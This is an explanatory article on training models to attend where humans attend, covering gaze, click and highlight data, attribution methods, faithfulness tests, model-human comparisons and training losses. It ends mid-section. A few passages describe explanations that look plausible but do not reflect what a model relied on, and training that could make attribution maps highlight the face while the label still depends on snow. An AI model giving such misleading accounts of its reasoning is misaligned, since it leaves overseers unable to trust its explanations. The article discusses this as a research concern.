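# Should AI models be trained to attend where humans attend?

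## What does it mean to attend where people attend?

Ordinary training rewards a machine-learning model only for the right output, such as the correct name for the animal in a photo. Human-attention supervision also rewards the model for relying on the same parts of the photo that people rely on. Researchers learn what people rely on from evidence such as eye movements, mouse clicks and highlighted words. The method, which also applies to text, is a response to the fact that models often reach the right answer from evidence that a person would dismiss.

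*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) found that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with written labels, correctly labelled a small bird called the water ouzel but relied on the water around the bird instead of the bird. The paper's method groups similar patches of a photo into regions, blocks CLIP's access to one region at a time, and measures how much worse the photo then matches the label. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) studied maps of where people click to mark what matters for recognising an object. People picked parts of the face for animals and the spade for a shovel, and they generally picked less of the surroundings than neural networks did.

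The water is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. It works on in-distribution data, meaning test photos that resemble the training photos, but not on out-of-distribution data, such as a photo of a water ouzel on a lawn. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) addresses the same problem, which it calls spurious correlation, by pasting objects onto new backgrounds during training, so human attention is not the only proposed remedy.

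To test whether CLIP uses backgrounds as a shortcut, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted wildlife photos by background in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. One version of CLIP recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass. The background may not explain the whole drop, because they kept only the animals and backgrounds where CLIP's accuracy fell, and a bear on grass may also differ from a bear on snow in pose or distance. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy still differed between the easy photos, such as bears on snow, and the hard ones, such as bears on grass, after the backgrounds were removed. Agarwal and colleagues, using the same photos, attributed a similar share of errors to background reliance in both groups, 6.23% in the easy one and 7.26% in the hard one. Most of the errors were mix-ups between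 similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

Accuracy also misleads in the other direction. CLIP identified the water ouzel correctly, so an accuracy score would not have revealed any problem with what it relied on. Checking whether a model relies on the same things as people requires a direct test of the model and data from people.

### Recording people

A human attention map shows which parts of an input people looked at, clicked on or marked as important, and these three activities are not interchangeable.

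An eye tracker records where a person's eyes rest and for how long. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (de Langis and Kang, 2022) recorded the eyes of 20 readers 1,000 times a second. Using this kind of data to study attention relies on the "eye-mind assumption", which holds that the eyes stay on whatever the mind is processing, and stay longer when the processing is harder. The assumption doesn't always hold, because readers take in about 21 characters at a glance and so read many short words without looking directly at them. A long gaze may also reflect a word's difficulty rather than its relevance to the judgement the reader is making. To isolate the gaze that rudeness attracts, de Langis and Kang told readers to expect polite texts, included a few rude ones, and subtracted the gaze of other readers who had expected rudeness.

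People can also look at something without using it, so where they look may not show what they relied on. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and the last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of them did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking confirmed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

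Mouse-based methods are cheaper and record a more deliberate kind of attention. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave online workers a blurred photo and a question about it, and asked them to rub the mouse over the regions they needed to sharpen. Workers who did not know the answer sometimes stopped too early. For example, a worker asked how many players were in a picture might sharpen two and miss the third. A better version gave workers the answer and asked them to sharpen only as much as someone else would need to answer the question. A second group, who saw only the partly sharpened images, answered with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for images from the first version and 80.0% for the original photos. The version that worked best therefore records what one person thinks another needs to see, and it leaves out whatever the worker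 learned from the blurred photo.

The click maps that Fel and colleagues used come from two games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. In both, one player clicks on the important parts of a photo, the game reveals those parts to a partner, and the partner tries to name the object. The partner is a human in Clicktionary and a neural network in ClickMe. Each pixel's value in the finished map is the probability that a player clicked on it.

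For text, researchers mostly collect rationales, the words a person highlights as the reason for a label. Annotators often have to follow instructions about what to highlight. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) describes a dataset of common-sense questions for which workers had to highlight words that justified an answer already marked as correct. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven text datasets with human rationales, describes another in which workers judged whether a second sentence followed from a first. If the first neither implied nor contradicted the second, workers could highlight words only in the second. A model trained to match those rationales would learn that rule along with the human reasoning. De Langis and Kang compared gaze with highlights on the same texts and found that the two overlapped only in part.

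### Reading the model

There are also several ways to find out what a model relied on. The easiest is to read its attention weights. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models and many versions of CLIP, works in layers, and each layer rebuilds the representation of every word or image patch as a weighted mixture of the others. The attention weights are the weights in that mixture. Their name does not justify comparing them to where a human looks. After a few layers, the position that started as one word also holds information from its neighbours, so a large weight on "acting" may really bring in "superb" from the end of the sentence. DeYoung and colleagues say this mixing is probably why attention weights often fail as explanations.

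The alternative is an attribution map, an estimate of how much each part of the input affected the output. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) divides the usual methods into two families. Gradient methods compute how fast the model's confidence would change if one pixel, or the numbers that encode one word, changed very slightly. Deletion methods remove or cover a part of the input, run the model again and record the change in confidence. Gradients are quick to compute, while deletion typically takes one run of the model per word. LIME, a well-known deletion method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the results.

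These readings can disagree about one prediction without any of them being wrong, because they measure different quantities. Suppose a model is almost certain that a photo shows a polar bear. The slope over the snow may be close to zero because making a patch slightly greyer changes nothing, while covering all the snow makes the model lose confidence in the label. The result of deletion can also depend on whether one fills the hole with black, noise or blur. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, cite disagreement on single inputs as a reason to test explanations before trusting them. A claim that a model "attends to the face" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reading used.

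### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be good in two ways. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and researchers often measure it as overlap with human maps or rationales. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model's output depended on.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give an example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. A classifier is paired with a second component that learns to write explanations from ones written by people. Its explanations resemble what a person would write, but nothing ties them to what the classifier did. They imagine a judge who believes such an explanation when it accompanies a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that human ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone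 who could see whether it was true of the model would not need it.

*Why Should I Trust You?* gives an example of the opposite. It deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 new photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. LIME's explanation for a husky that the classifier mistook for a wolf highlighted the snow. This was faithful to the classifier, though snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf. The explanation would score badly on overlap with a human map of the animal's face, but it was very useful. Of 27 graduate students who saw the classifier's predictions, 10 trusted it before seeing explanations and 3 afterwards, and the number who suspected that it relied on snow rose from 12 to 25.

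Since people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, DeYoung and colleagues measure it with two deletion tests. Write p for the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(rationale alone)

If the highlighted words mattered, removing them should lower the model's confidence, so high comprehensiveness is good. If they were enough by themselves, keeping only them should barely change its confidence, so low sufficiency is, confusingly, also good. In an invented example, a model rates the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive with probability 0.90.

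| Proposed rationale | p without it | p with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "The plot" | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

"Superb" passes both tests and "The plot" fails both, but real cases are messier. If the review also called the film "moving", and either word were enough for the model, deleting "superb" alone would change nothing. Its comprehensiveness would be zero even though the model uses it. The tests work best when each part of the input contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. Sufficiency can also be negative. In an example from Kamp and colleagues, a model rated the words "the greatest family-oriented" more positive alone than in their full sentence, because the rest of the sentence made the rating less positive. Deletion also leaves ungrammatical fragments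 unlike anything in the training data, which may account for some of the change in confidence.

Even so, the methods for identifying which words a model relies on score differently on these tests. On the dataset of sentence pairs, DeYoung and colleagues used each method to rank the words for the same model, deleted increasing numbers of the top-ranked words, and averaged the model's loss of confidence. The average loss was 0.437 for LIME, 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention weights, and 0.081 when words were deleted at random. The words with the highest attention weights therefore mattered little more than random ones. The test somewhat favors LIME, which also works by deleting words.

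Human rationales may also fail these tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that researchers commonly use human highlights as the gold standard, yet a rationale that resembles them may score poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This can happen because the scores depend on the model, which may use different words from the ones people highlighted.

### Scoring a model against people

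For images, researchers usually measure a model's agreement with people by rank correlation. Das and colleagues shrink the human map and the model's map to 14-by-14 grids, rank the cells in each from most to least important, and correlate the two rankings. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. If a person ranks four cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the correlation is 0.8. Comparing ranks is safer than comparing raw values because a simple setting can make a model's map sharper or more diffuse without changing the order of the cells.

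People do not agree perfectly with each other, so a model should not be expected to score 1. The top of the scale is the human ceiling, which is how well people's maps agree with one another. Das and colleagues collected three maps for each question and found a mean correlation of 0.623. Fel and colleagues split the ClickMe players at random into two halves, correlated the halves' maps, repeated this 1,000 times and got 0.66. They then divided each model's correlation by 0.66, so a model with a raw score of 0.33 would count as 50% aligned. Averaging over more people smooths out individual differences and tends to raise the ceiling, which makes percentages from different datasets hard to compare. For rationales, DeYoung and colleagues report agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.62 to 0.85, depending on the dataset.

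A map can also score fairly well without containing any information about the photo. People photograph things in the middle of the frame and ask questions about them, so human maps lean towards the centre. Das and colleagues found that a single centre-weighted map, used for every photo, correlated at 0.458 with the human maps, almost three-quarters of their human ceiling. Fel and colleagues guard against this by scoring the average of all the human maps as if it were a model.

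### Why train for it at all?

The main hope is that models will be more accurate on out-of-distribution data, since a model that relies on the bear's face should recognize the bear as well on grass as on snow. Another hope is that models' explanations will be more useful to people, because a doctor or a judge can check a reason more easily when it involves evidence they know. Oversight might also get easier. Fel and colleagues expect more human-like models to be more predictable, and a supervisor can plan for predictable mistakes.

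The training may discard features that predict well but that people do not notice. Fel and colleagues' finding that the most accurate networks had drifted away from human maps gives this worry some support. The training may also produce explanations that only look right. For example, the attribution map may now highlight the animal's face while the label still depends on the snow.

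## Do models already attend where people do?

Most models that researchers have compared with people rely on only some of the regions or words that people do. How close the match looks depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In several studies, a fixed blob in the middle of the frame predicts people's attention about as well as the models do.

### The first comparisons

Some models that answer questions about photos give each region of the photo a weight before they answer. In 2016 Das and colleagues compared those weights with the regions that online workers had sharpened to answer the same questions. The models did not seem to rely on the same regions as people. Those models are long obsolete, and the study now matters mostly for its method and the objections it drew.

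Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, raised several of those objections. Mouse traces are noisier than eye tracking, and nobody supervised the workers. Das and colleagues also dropped the cases that correlated positively with a centred map, to correct for people's bias towards the centre, and this left an unusual set of photos.

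Lai and colleagues instead used recorded gaze and a score called shuffled AUC, the probability that a model gives more weight to a spot where people looked in a given picture than to a spot where they looked in a different one. Both spots tend to lie near the centre, so a model gains nothing by favouring the centre, and 0.5 is chance. When networks had to outline the most prominent object in a photo, the attention they had learned without human guidance scored 0.67 to 0.76. Maps of people's own attention, scored the same way, got 0.86 to 0.90. The gap was wider for networks that named the action in a video, which scored 0.64 to 0.75, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 for people's maps.

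Agreement with people was higher when the network did well only on the first task, outlining the most prominent object in a photo. One network's agreement score was 0.89 on the 100 photos it outlined best and 0.64 on the 100 it outlined worst. On film clips, a similar network scored 0.71 whether or not it named the action correctly. Outlining the most prominent object is close to finding what draws the eye, so the first result is unsurprising and is probably weak evidence about tasks that require more than finding the object.

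### Eighty-four image networks

Fel and colleagues made a much larger comparison, using 84 networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories. Most were convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining the outputs of small local filters. The rest included vision transformers, networks trained without labels, and networks trained to withstand noise or deliberate tampering. For each network, they computed a gradient map of every test photo and correlated it with the photo's ClickMe map.

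DenseNet121, a convolutional network, matched people best, at 38% of the human ceiling (a raw correlation of about 0.25). Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate of all at 85.8%, reached only 22% of the ceiling, the same as BagNet33, which is 63% accurate.

Only 42 of the 84 networks predicted where people clicked on a photo better than the control, which was the average human map. That map is the same for every photo and is brightest near the middle.

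The trend also appeared on 200 photos from Clicktionary, the version of the game with two human players. This makes it less likely that the trend arose only because ClickMe players learned to click on whatever helps their neural-network partner.

A second worry is that newer networks may have noisier gradients, which would lower their scores even if they relied on the same things as older networks. Fel and colleagues ran another experiment that avoids this problem because it compares answers instead of maps. They meant it to test how people and networks use the important parts of a photo, rather than where those parts are. They took 100 photos of animals and 100 of other things and showed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as important, on a background of scrambled noise. Each photo appeared for 400 milliseconds, and the 199 participants had 550 milliseconds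 in all to press a button for "animal" or "not an animal". The networks saw the same images, and their answer counted as "animal" if their top category was an animal.

This gives one curve for people and one for each network, showing how quickly accuracy rises as more of the object appears. More accurate networks again had less human-like curves. An ordinary vision transformer needed to see more of the object than people did to reach the same relative accuracy.

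The best match on this test was BagNet33, which is odd because it adds up evidence from small patches with little regard for how they are arranged, and few people would say human vision works that way. The time limit may explain part of the result. Fel and colleagues chose it to capture the first fast sweep of visual processing and cut off the slower stages in which the brain revisits what it saw. A network can therefore match people under this limit and still have little in common with people who have time to look carefully.

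Why accuracy and agreement should pull apart is unclear. Fel and colleagues offer two explanations and find them equally likely. The newest networks may have become better than people at ImageNet by using evidence that people miss, or they may be exploiting shortcuts in a dataset whose labels contain many errors. The 84 networks also differ in design, size and training data all at once, so the comparison cannot show that accuracy itself drives the drift. (Fel and colleagues also trained four networks on the ClickMe maps, and those departed from the trend.)

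### Do more accurate models still match people less?

Later evidence is mixed. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) compared the attention of three kinds of network, none trained on gaze data, with recorded human gaze on bird photos, chest X-rays and faces. The cleanest comparison is between two versions of one vision transformer. Training on the new task adjusted the whole network in one version, but most of the other stayed frozen after earlier, general training, which made it less accurate every time.

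| Images | Version | Accuracy | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Fully trained | 87.6% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Frozen | 83.7% | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Chest X-rays | Fully trained | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays | Frozen | 73.8% | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| Faces | Fully trained | 97.9% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Frozen | 70.2% | 0.44 | 0.28 |

On birds and faces, the more accurate version matched people better, the reverse of what Fel and colleagues found across networks. On X-rays, the less accurate version matched people better by overlap (Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical maps), but the more accurate version did better by correlation.

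The scores disagree even more for a third network, Vision Mamba, a newer design that processes the patches of an image in sequence. It had the highest overlap with gaze on X-rays, 0.82, but a correlation of −0.01. Stefani and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network attends to the right place but with the wrong emphasis. That seems generous, because two maps that both spread thinly over the whole image would also overlap heavily and have zero correlation. The network was right on only 64% of these images, the lowest accuracy of any network they tested on them.

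In another late-2026 study, *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues gave 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 models to compare which questions each group got wrong. People saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after it. Their accuracy ranged from 66.9% after 80 milliseconds to 81.0% with the question first and no time limit.

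The less accurate models, such as CLIP, mostly missed the questions that people missed after a glimpse. The errors of the most accurate models overlapped more with those of people who could take their time. This was true even of Gemini-3.8-Flash, which scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition. So on this measure better models err more like careful viewers, though the likeness is modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best pairing of a model with a group of people reached about 0.4, while one person agreed with the rest at 0.63 under the easiest condition. Kang and colleagues also recorded gaze by webcam, but they compared only how spread out the maps were, and they call that part preliminary.

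The decline that Fel and colleagues measured is well supported for ImageNet classifiers up to 2022, but these later results give no reason to treat it as a general law.

### Vision-language models

The 84 networks only name objects. Models that describe a photo in words have to select the relevant part of the photo for each word, which is closer to what people do when they look around a scene for a purpose. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) built four such models to find out which part of the design makes attention human-like.

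Each model has an encoder, which turns the photo into a grid of 196 patches, and a decoder, which writes the caption one word at a time. For each word, the decoder gives every patch an attention weight, and averaging these weights over the words produces a map. The encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The decoder is either an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from one word to the next, or a Transformer, which can draw on all the earlier words directly. All four combinations were trained on the same captions with the same settings.

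The researchers recorded the eye movements of 49 students while they looked at 200 photos with people in them. Twenty-two of the students described the scene. The other 27 chose a person in the photo and said what that person was paying attention to. The models did both tasks.

The models with LSTM decoders reached 81 to 89% of the human ceiling, while those with Transformer decoders reached 47 to 74%. The choice of decoder explained nearly five times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of encoder. But the Transformer decoders were also larger and deeper, so size may account for some of the difference.

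The raw correlations in the two studies are almost the same, 0.22 to 0.24 for Christian and colleagues and about 0.25 for DenseNet121 on ClickMe. The percentages, 89% and 38%, are far apart because the ceilings differ. The ClickMe ceiling of 0.66 comes from averages over many players, whereas Christian and colleagues compared one student with another, and two individuals looking at the same photo agree at only 0.25 to 0.27. A high percentage of that low ceiling means that the model predicts a person's gaze poorly, but nearly as well as another person's gaze would.

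The better-aligned maps were also less human in how widely they spread. Of the 196 patches, people concentrated their gaze on the equivalent of 18 in one task and 26 in the other, while the LSTM decoders spread their weight over about 195 and the Transformer decoders over 91 to 148. Rank correlation does not penalise this, because even an almost flat map can put the patches in the right order. Christian and colleagues add that people's eyes wander over a new photo before they know what to say about it, and a map that covers everything will overlap with some of that wandering.

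The LSTM maps also changed less with the task than people's gaze maps did. For the same photo, an LSTM model's maps in the two tasks correlated at 0.75 to 0.77, while people's correlated at 0.66. The Transformer decoders' maps changed more than people's, correlating at about 0.35.

When Christian and colleagues used the same maps to predict brain scans of eight people, the choice of encoder affected how well the maps predicted the scans, but the choice of decoder had no overall effect. A design choice that makes a model more humanlike when compared with eye movements may therefore not make it more humanlike by other measures.

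### Centre bias

Christian and colleagues also scored three maps that involve no captioning model: the average gaze map from the other 199 photos, the outline of every person in the photo, and the output of a simple edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply. They then repeated the comparison after removing the average map's contribution from both the scores and the ceiling, so that only agreement specific to each photo counted. The figures are percentages of the human ceiling.

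| Map | Person's attention | Scene | Person's attention, centre removed | Scene, centre removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional + LSTM | 89 | 89 | 68 | 54 |
| Vision transformer + LSTM | 81 | 83 | 66 | 63 |
| Convolutional + Transformer | 74 | 60 | 54 | 48 |
| Vision transformer + Transformer | 57 | 47 | 52 | 36 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86 | 94 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76 | 66 | 54 | 32 |
| Average gaze map | 74 | 94 | −2 | −3 |
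| Outlines of people | 98 | 80 | 92 | 72 |
| Edge detector | 67 | 80 | 53 | 66 |

When the task was to describe the scene, the average gaze map, which doesn't use the photo, beat all four trained models. When the task was about a person, marking every person also beat all four. When the centre is discounted, the best model's score on scenes falls from 89% to 63%, and the edge detector does slightly better. The advantage of LSTM decoders also shrinks, and in one of the four comparisons it is no longer statistically significant.

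The two large pretrained models in the table have 7 and 9 billion parameters, while the best of the small ones has about 63 million. Molmo keeps most of its score after the correction and is by far the closest of the six models to people. Qwen3.5 does worse than some of the small models, so size alone does not bring a model closer. Molmo's maps were also the most similar to the edge detector's output. Part of its success may therefore come from favoring sharp detail, as people also do, though an edge detector alone gets only 66%, compared with Molmo's 89%.

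A raw score is hard to interpret without a centre baseline. The early work has this problem, as does the 84-network comparison to a lesser degree, since it reports the baseline but does not subtract it.

### Which map is the model's map?

An LSTM decoder of this kind produces one attention map per word. A Transformer produces many, because each layer contains several attention heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. The small Transformer decoders had 32 heads and Molmo has 784. Christian and colleagues used four-fifths of the photos to find the head that best matched people, then scored it on the rest so that luck did not inflate the result. Even with the best of their 32 heads, the small Transformers matched people less closely than the LSTM decoders did.

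Still, choosing the best head favors the model. A close match shows that some part of the network produces a human-like attention map, but not that the caption depends on that part. A model with 784 heads also has more chances to contain one that resembles human gaze.

Other choices can change the score even when the network stays the same. Blurring the maps raised agreement by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Stefani and colleagues computed attribution maps for the same convolutional network on chest X-rays in different ways, and got a correlation with gaze of 0.15 with one common method and 0.35 with another. That difference is larger than many that such studies report between networks.

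How a model was trained matters too. Christian and colleagues cite *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025), which compared vision transformers' attention with human eye tracking. Attention resembled human gaze after self-supervised training, in which a network learns from photos without labels, but not when the same design was trained to predict labels. If this holds up, a network can come to attend somewhat as people do without any data about human attention, and training on labels may be one thing that prevents this. The result would also be consistent with the suspicion that labels encourage models to learn shortcuts.

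### Readers and language models

For text, *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared the eye movements of 12 readers with three early transformer language models, BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The readers judged the sentiment of sentences from film reviews and looked for stated relations in sentences from Wikipedia. They also read some of the Wikipedia sentences without a task.

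The method used to measure a model's attention greatly affects how well it matches human gaze. On the 48 sentences that people read both with and without a task, the average of BERT's last-layer attention weights correlated with gaze at 0.12. Another method, attention flow, treats the weights as the widths of pipes that connect words from one layer to the next and computes how much could flow back to each original word. Its correlation with gaze was 0.69 for ordinary reading and 0.62 for reading with the task. People's own gaze in the two conditions correlated at 0.72.

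Brandl and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on the same task the readers had done. This made no significant difference to how closely its attention matched theirs. On the 48 sentences, the flow scores went from 0.69 to 0.67 and from 0.62 to 0.61. The last-layer average rose on the task, from 0.12 to 0.23, but stayed weak. Both before and after fine-tuning, BERT's flow matched ordinary reading better than reading for the task, so its similarity to people seems to reflect mostly general reading habits.

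Text has an equivalent of centre bias, because people dwell on rare words whatever they are reading for. Word rarity alone correlated with gaze at 0.58 in ordinary reading and 0.49 when people read for the task. On the film reviews, it matched readers' gaze better than any of the three language models did. E-Z Reader, a hand-built simulation of eye movements that takes no account of sentiment, also matched it better than all three.

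How closely a model's map of important words matched human gaze was also a poor guide to which words a model needs. Brandl and colleagues fed the fine-tuned BERT a sentence's words in order of estimated importance and recorded how quickly its confidence in the right label rose. The best orderings came from two small networks whose maps matched human gaze less well than BERT's attention flow did. Ordering words by rarity was worse than adding them at random. Ordering words by human gaze worked fairly well on the Wikipedia task, where only the two small networks did better.

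### Agreement on where but not on how

Even a high score that survives these corrections measures only location. On Stefani and colleagues' face photos, a convolutional network's maps correlated with gaze at 0.68 to 0.71, among the best results in their study. But people looked mainly at the nose and around the eyes, while the network relied mainly on the mouth and cheeks. Both maps give more weight to the face than to the background, which alone probably accounts for much of the correlation. The difference within the face may also be smaller than it looks, because a person who looks at someone's nose can still see the mouth.

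The reverse problem, in which a model attends where people do but uses different features, is harder to detect. Thomas Fel, the first author of the 84-network comparison, argues in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that attribution maps show where a model looks but not what it perceives there. Suppose a person recognises a polar bear by the shape of its head and a network recognises it by the texture of the fur on its head. Their maps would coincide, and the score would be close to perfect, but only the person would recognise a line drawing of the bear, which has the shape and none of the fur.

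## How is a model trained on human attention?

Training a network means adjusting its parameters, in many small steps, to lower a number called the loss. Ordinarily the loss measures only how wrong the output is. Human-attention supervision adds a second number, which measures how far the model departs from the human data:

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch

The constant λ (lambda) sets how much the mismatch counts. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the mismatch. The measure can be a distance between two maps or a test of how the model answers when part of the photo is missing. Either way, the method needs human data only during training, and the finished model takes the same input as any other.

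### Matching attention weights

The most direct method compares the model's attention weights with a human attention map. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that follow instructions in words. An eye tracker records where a human operator looks on the robot's camera feed while steering the robot. The researchers blur each gaze point, add up the blurred gaze on each patch of the image, and divide by the total so that the patches' shares sum to 1. The model's attention weights also sum to 1, so both are probability distributions over the same patches.

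The mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(G‖S) = Σⱼ Gⱼ ln(Gⱼ / Sⱼ)

Here Gⱼ is patch j's share of the human gaze, Sⱼ is the model's attention weight on that patch, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σⱼ means a sum over all patches. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. Suppose an image has only three patches:

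| Patch | Human share (G) | Model weight (S) | G ln(G/S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.877 |
| Plate | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| Table | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.161 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.635 |

The network computes its attention weights from a score for each patch, using softmax, a function that produces positive weights that sum to 1. The derivative of the divergence with respect to patch j's score is Sⱼ − Gⱼ, which is −0.5 for the cup, 0.1 for the plate and 0.4 for the table. Training moves each score in the opposite direction, so the cup's score rises and the other two fall. Subtracting these derivatives from the scores would give weights of about 0.35, 0.29 and 0.36, and the divergence would drop to 0.28. Real training changes the scores indirectly, through the parameters that produce them, and those parameters also affect the scores for every other image.

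λ works like an exchange rate between the two losses. Suppose one version of the model has a task loss of 0.50 and a divergence of 0.635, and another has a task loss of 0.52 and a divergence of 0.10. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.506 and 0.521, so the version that is better at the task wins. If λ is 0.1, they are 0.564 and 0.530, and the more human-like version wins. A small λ therefore mostly decides between solutions that do the task about equally well, while a large one gives up some of the task for a closer match. Pani and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 10.

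The order of the two distributions matters too. *Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) trains models to describe first-person video and uses KL(S‖G), which is 0.676 in the example. It mainly penalises attention to places where people did not look, whereas KL(G‖S) mainly penalises neglect of places where they did. KL(S‖G) also becomes infinite if the model gives any weight to a patch with no human gaze, which is one reason to blur the gaze points. *ChartGaze* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, avoids this by using a squared difference between the maps, with extra weight on the areas people looked at most.

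All these losses act on attention weights, which are only an intermediate step in the model. Later layers can discard what the attention brings in, and this weakness is a reason to use a measure that depends on the output.

### Penalising gradients in the wrong places

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the model for being sensitive to parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant. They measure this sensitivity by the gradient for each pixel. For one photo, the loss is:

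loss = −Σₖ yₖ ln ŷₖ + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ ln ŷₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the ordinary task loss, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. In the second term, xⱼ is the value of pixel j, and Aⱼ is 1 if a person marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so only irrelevant pixels add their squared gradients. The third term is a common penalty on large parameters θᵢ. Ross and colleagues set λ₁ so that the first two terms were roughly the same size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments.

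They penalized large gradients on irrelevant pixels, rather than rewarding large gradients on relevant ones, because the gradient for an irrelevant pixel should be near zero. A model that is already confident should often have small gradients on the relevant pixels too, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, because people sometimes mark the wrong ones.

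The formula uses logarithms of the probabilities because this worked best in practice. One likely reason is that a confident model's probabilities have a near-zero slope, as mentioned earlier. Suppose a classifier with two classes bases the probability p of "polar bear" only on s, the share of the background that is snow, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−20(s − 0.5))). When the background is all snow, p is 0.99995 and its slope is just 0.0009, although removing the snow would reduce p to 0.00005. The slope of the summed logarithms there is about −20, which is large enough to penalise. However, their slope is zero when the classifier is exactly undecided, so the penalty misses its reliance on snow at that point.

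Ross and colleagues illustrate the method with five-by-five-pixel images that a network can classify by either of two rules. In one class the four corners share a colour and the middle three pixels of the top row have three different colours, while in the other class neither is true. With ordinary training the network consistently learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. If nobody knows which pixels to mark, the researchers suggest marking the ones with the largest gradients in the first network, training a second network, and repeating. An expert can then choose among networks that rely on different evidence.

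#### Why this needs second derivatives

Training differentiates the loss with respect to each parameter. This loss already contains a derivative with respect to the pixels, so training has to differentiate twice. For example, a tiny model might compute the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is a pixel on the bear and x₂ is a pixel on the snow. The gradient for the snow pixel is w₂, so the penalty is λ₁w₂², and its derivative with respect to w₂ is 2λ₁w₂. Training subtracts a small multiple of this derivative from w₂, which makes the model less sensitive to the snow.

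In this model the gradient is itself a parameter. In a deep network it depends on nearly all the parameters, and the general rule for a score f, a pixel x and a parameter θ is:

∂/∂θ (∂f/∂x)² = 2 · (∂f/∂x) · (∂²f/∂θ∂x)

The last factor is the second derivative, which measures how much the sensitivity to the pixel changes when the parameter changes. Software computes the pixel gradients by working backwards through the network, then works backwards again through that calculation. This avoids writing out the full table of second derivatives, which would be enormous, but each training step still takes more time and memory than usual.

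The same kind of penalty also works inside a network. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) penalise the influence of a concept the network represents instead of the influence of a pixel. A model that screens résumés could then still represent an applicant's gender, but should not base its score on gender.

### Ranking losses

People can often say which parts of a photo matter more, even if they can't say how much each part matters. Two methods for models that answer questions about photos use only such comparisons. These models tend to answer from the question alone, for instance by calling bananas yellow even when they are unripe. In both methods, the model first divides a photo into regions that probably contain objects and represents each region by a list of numbers called a feature vector.

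Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, in *Taking a HINT*, start from the maps of sharpened regions that Das and colleagues collected. They give each region i a human score:

hᵢ = inside / (inside + outside)

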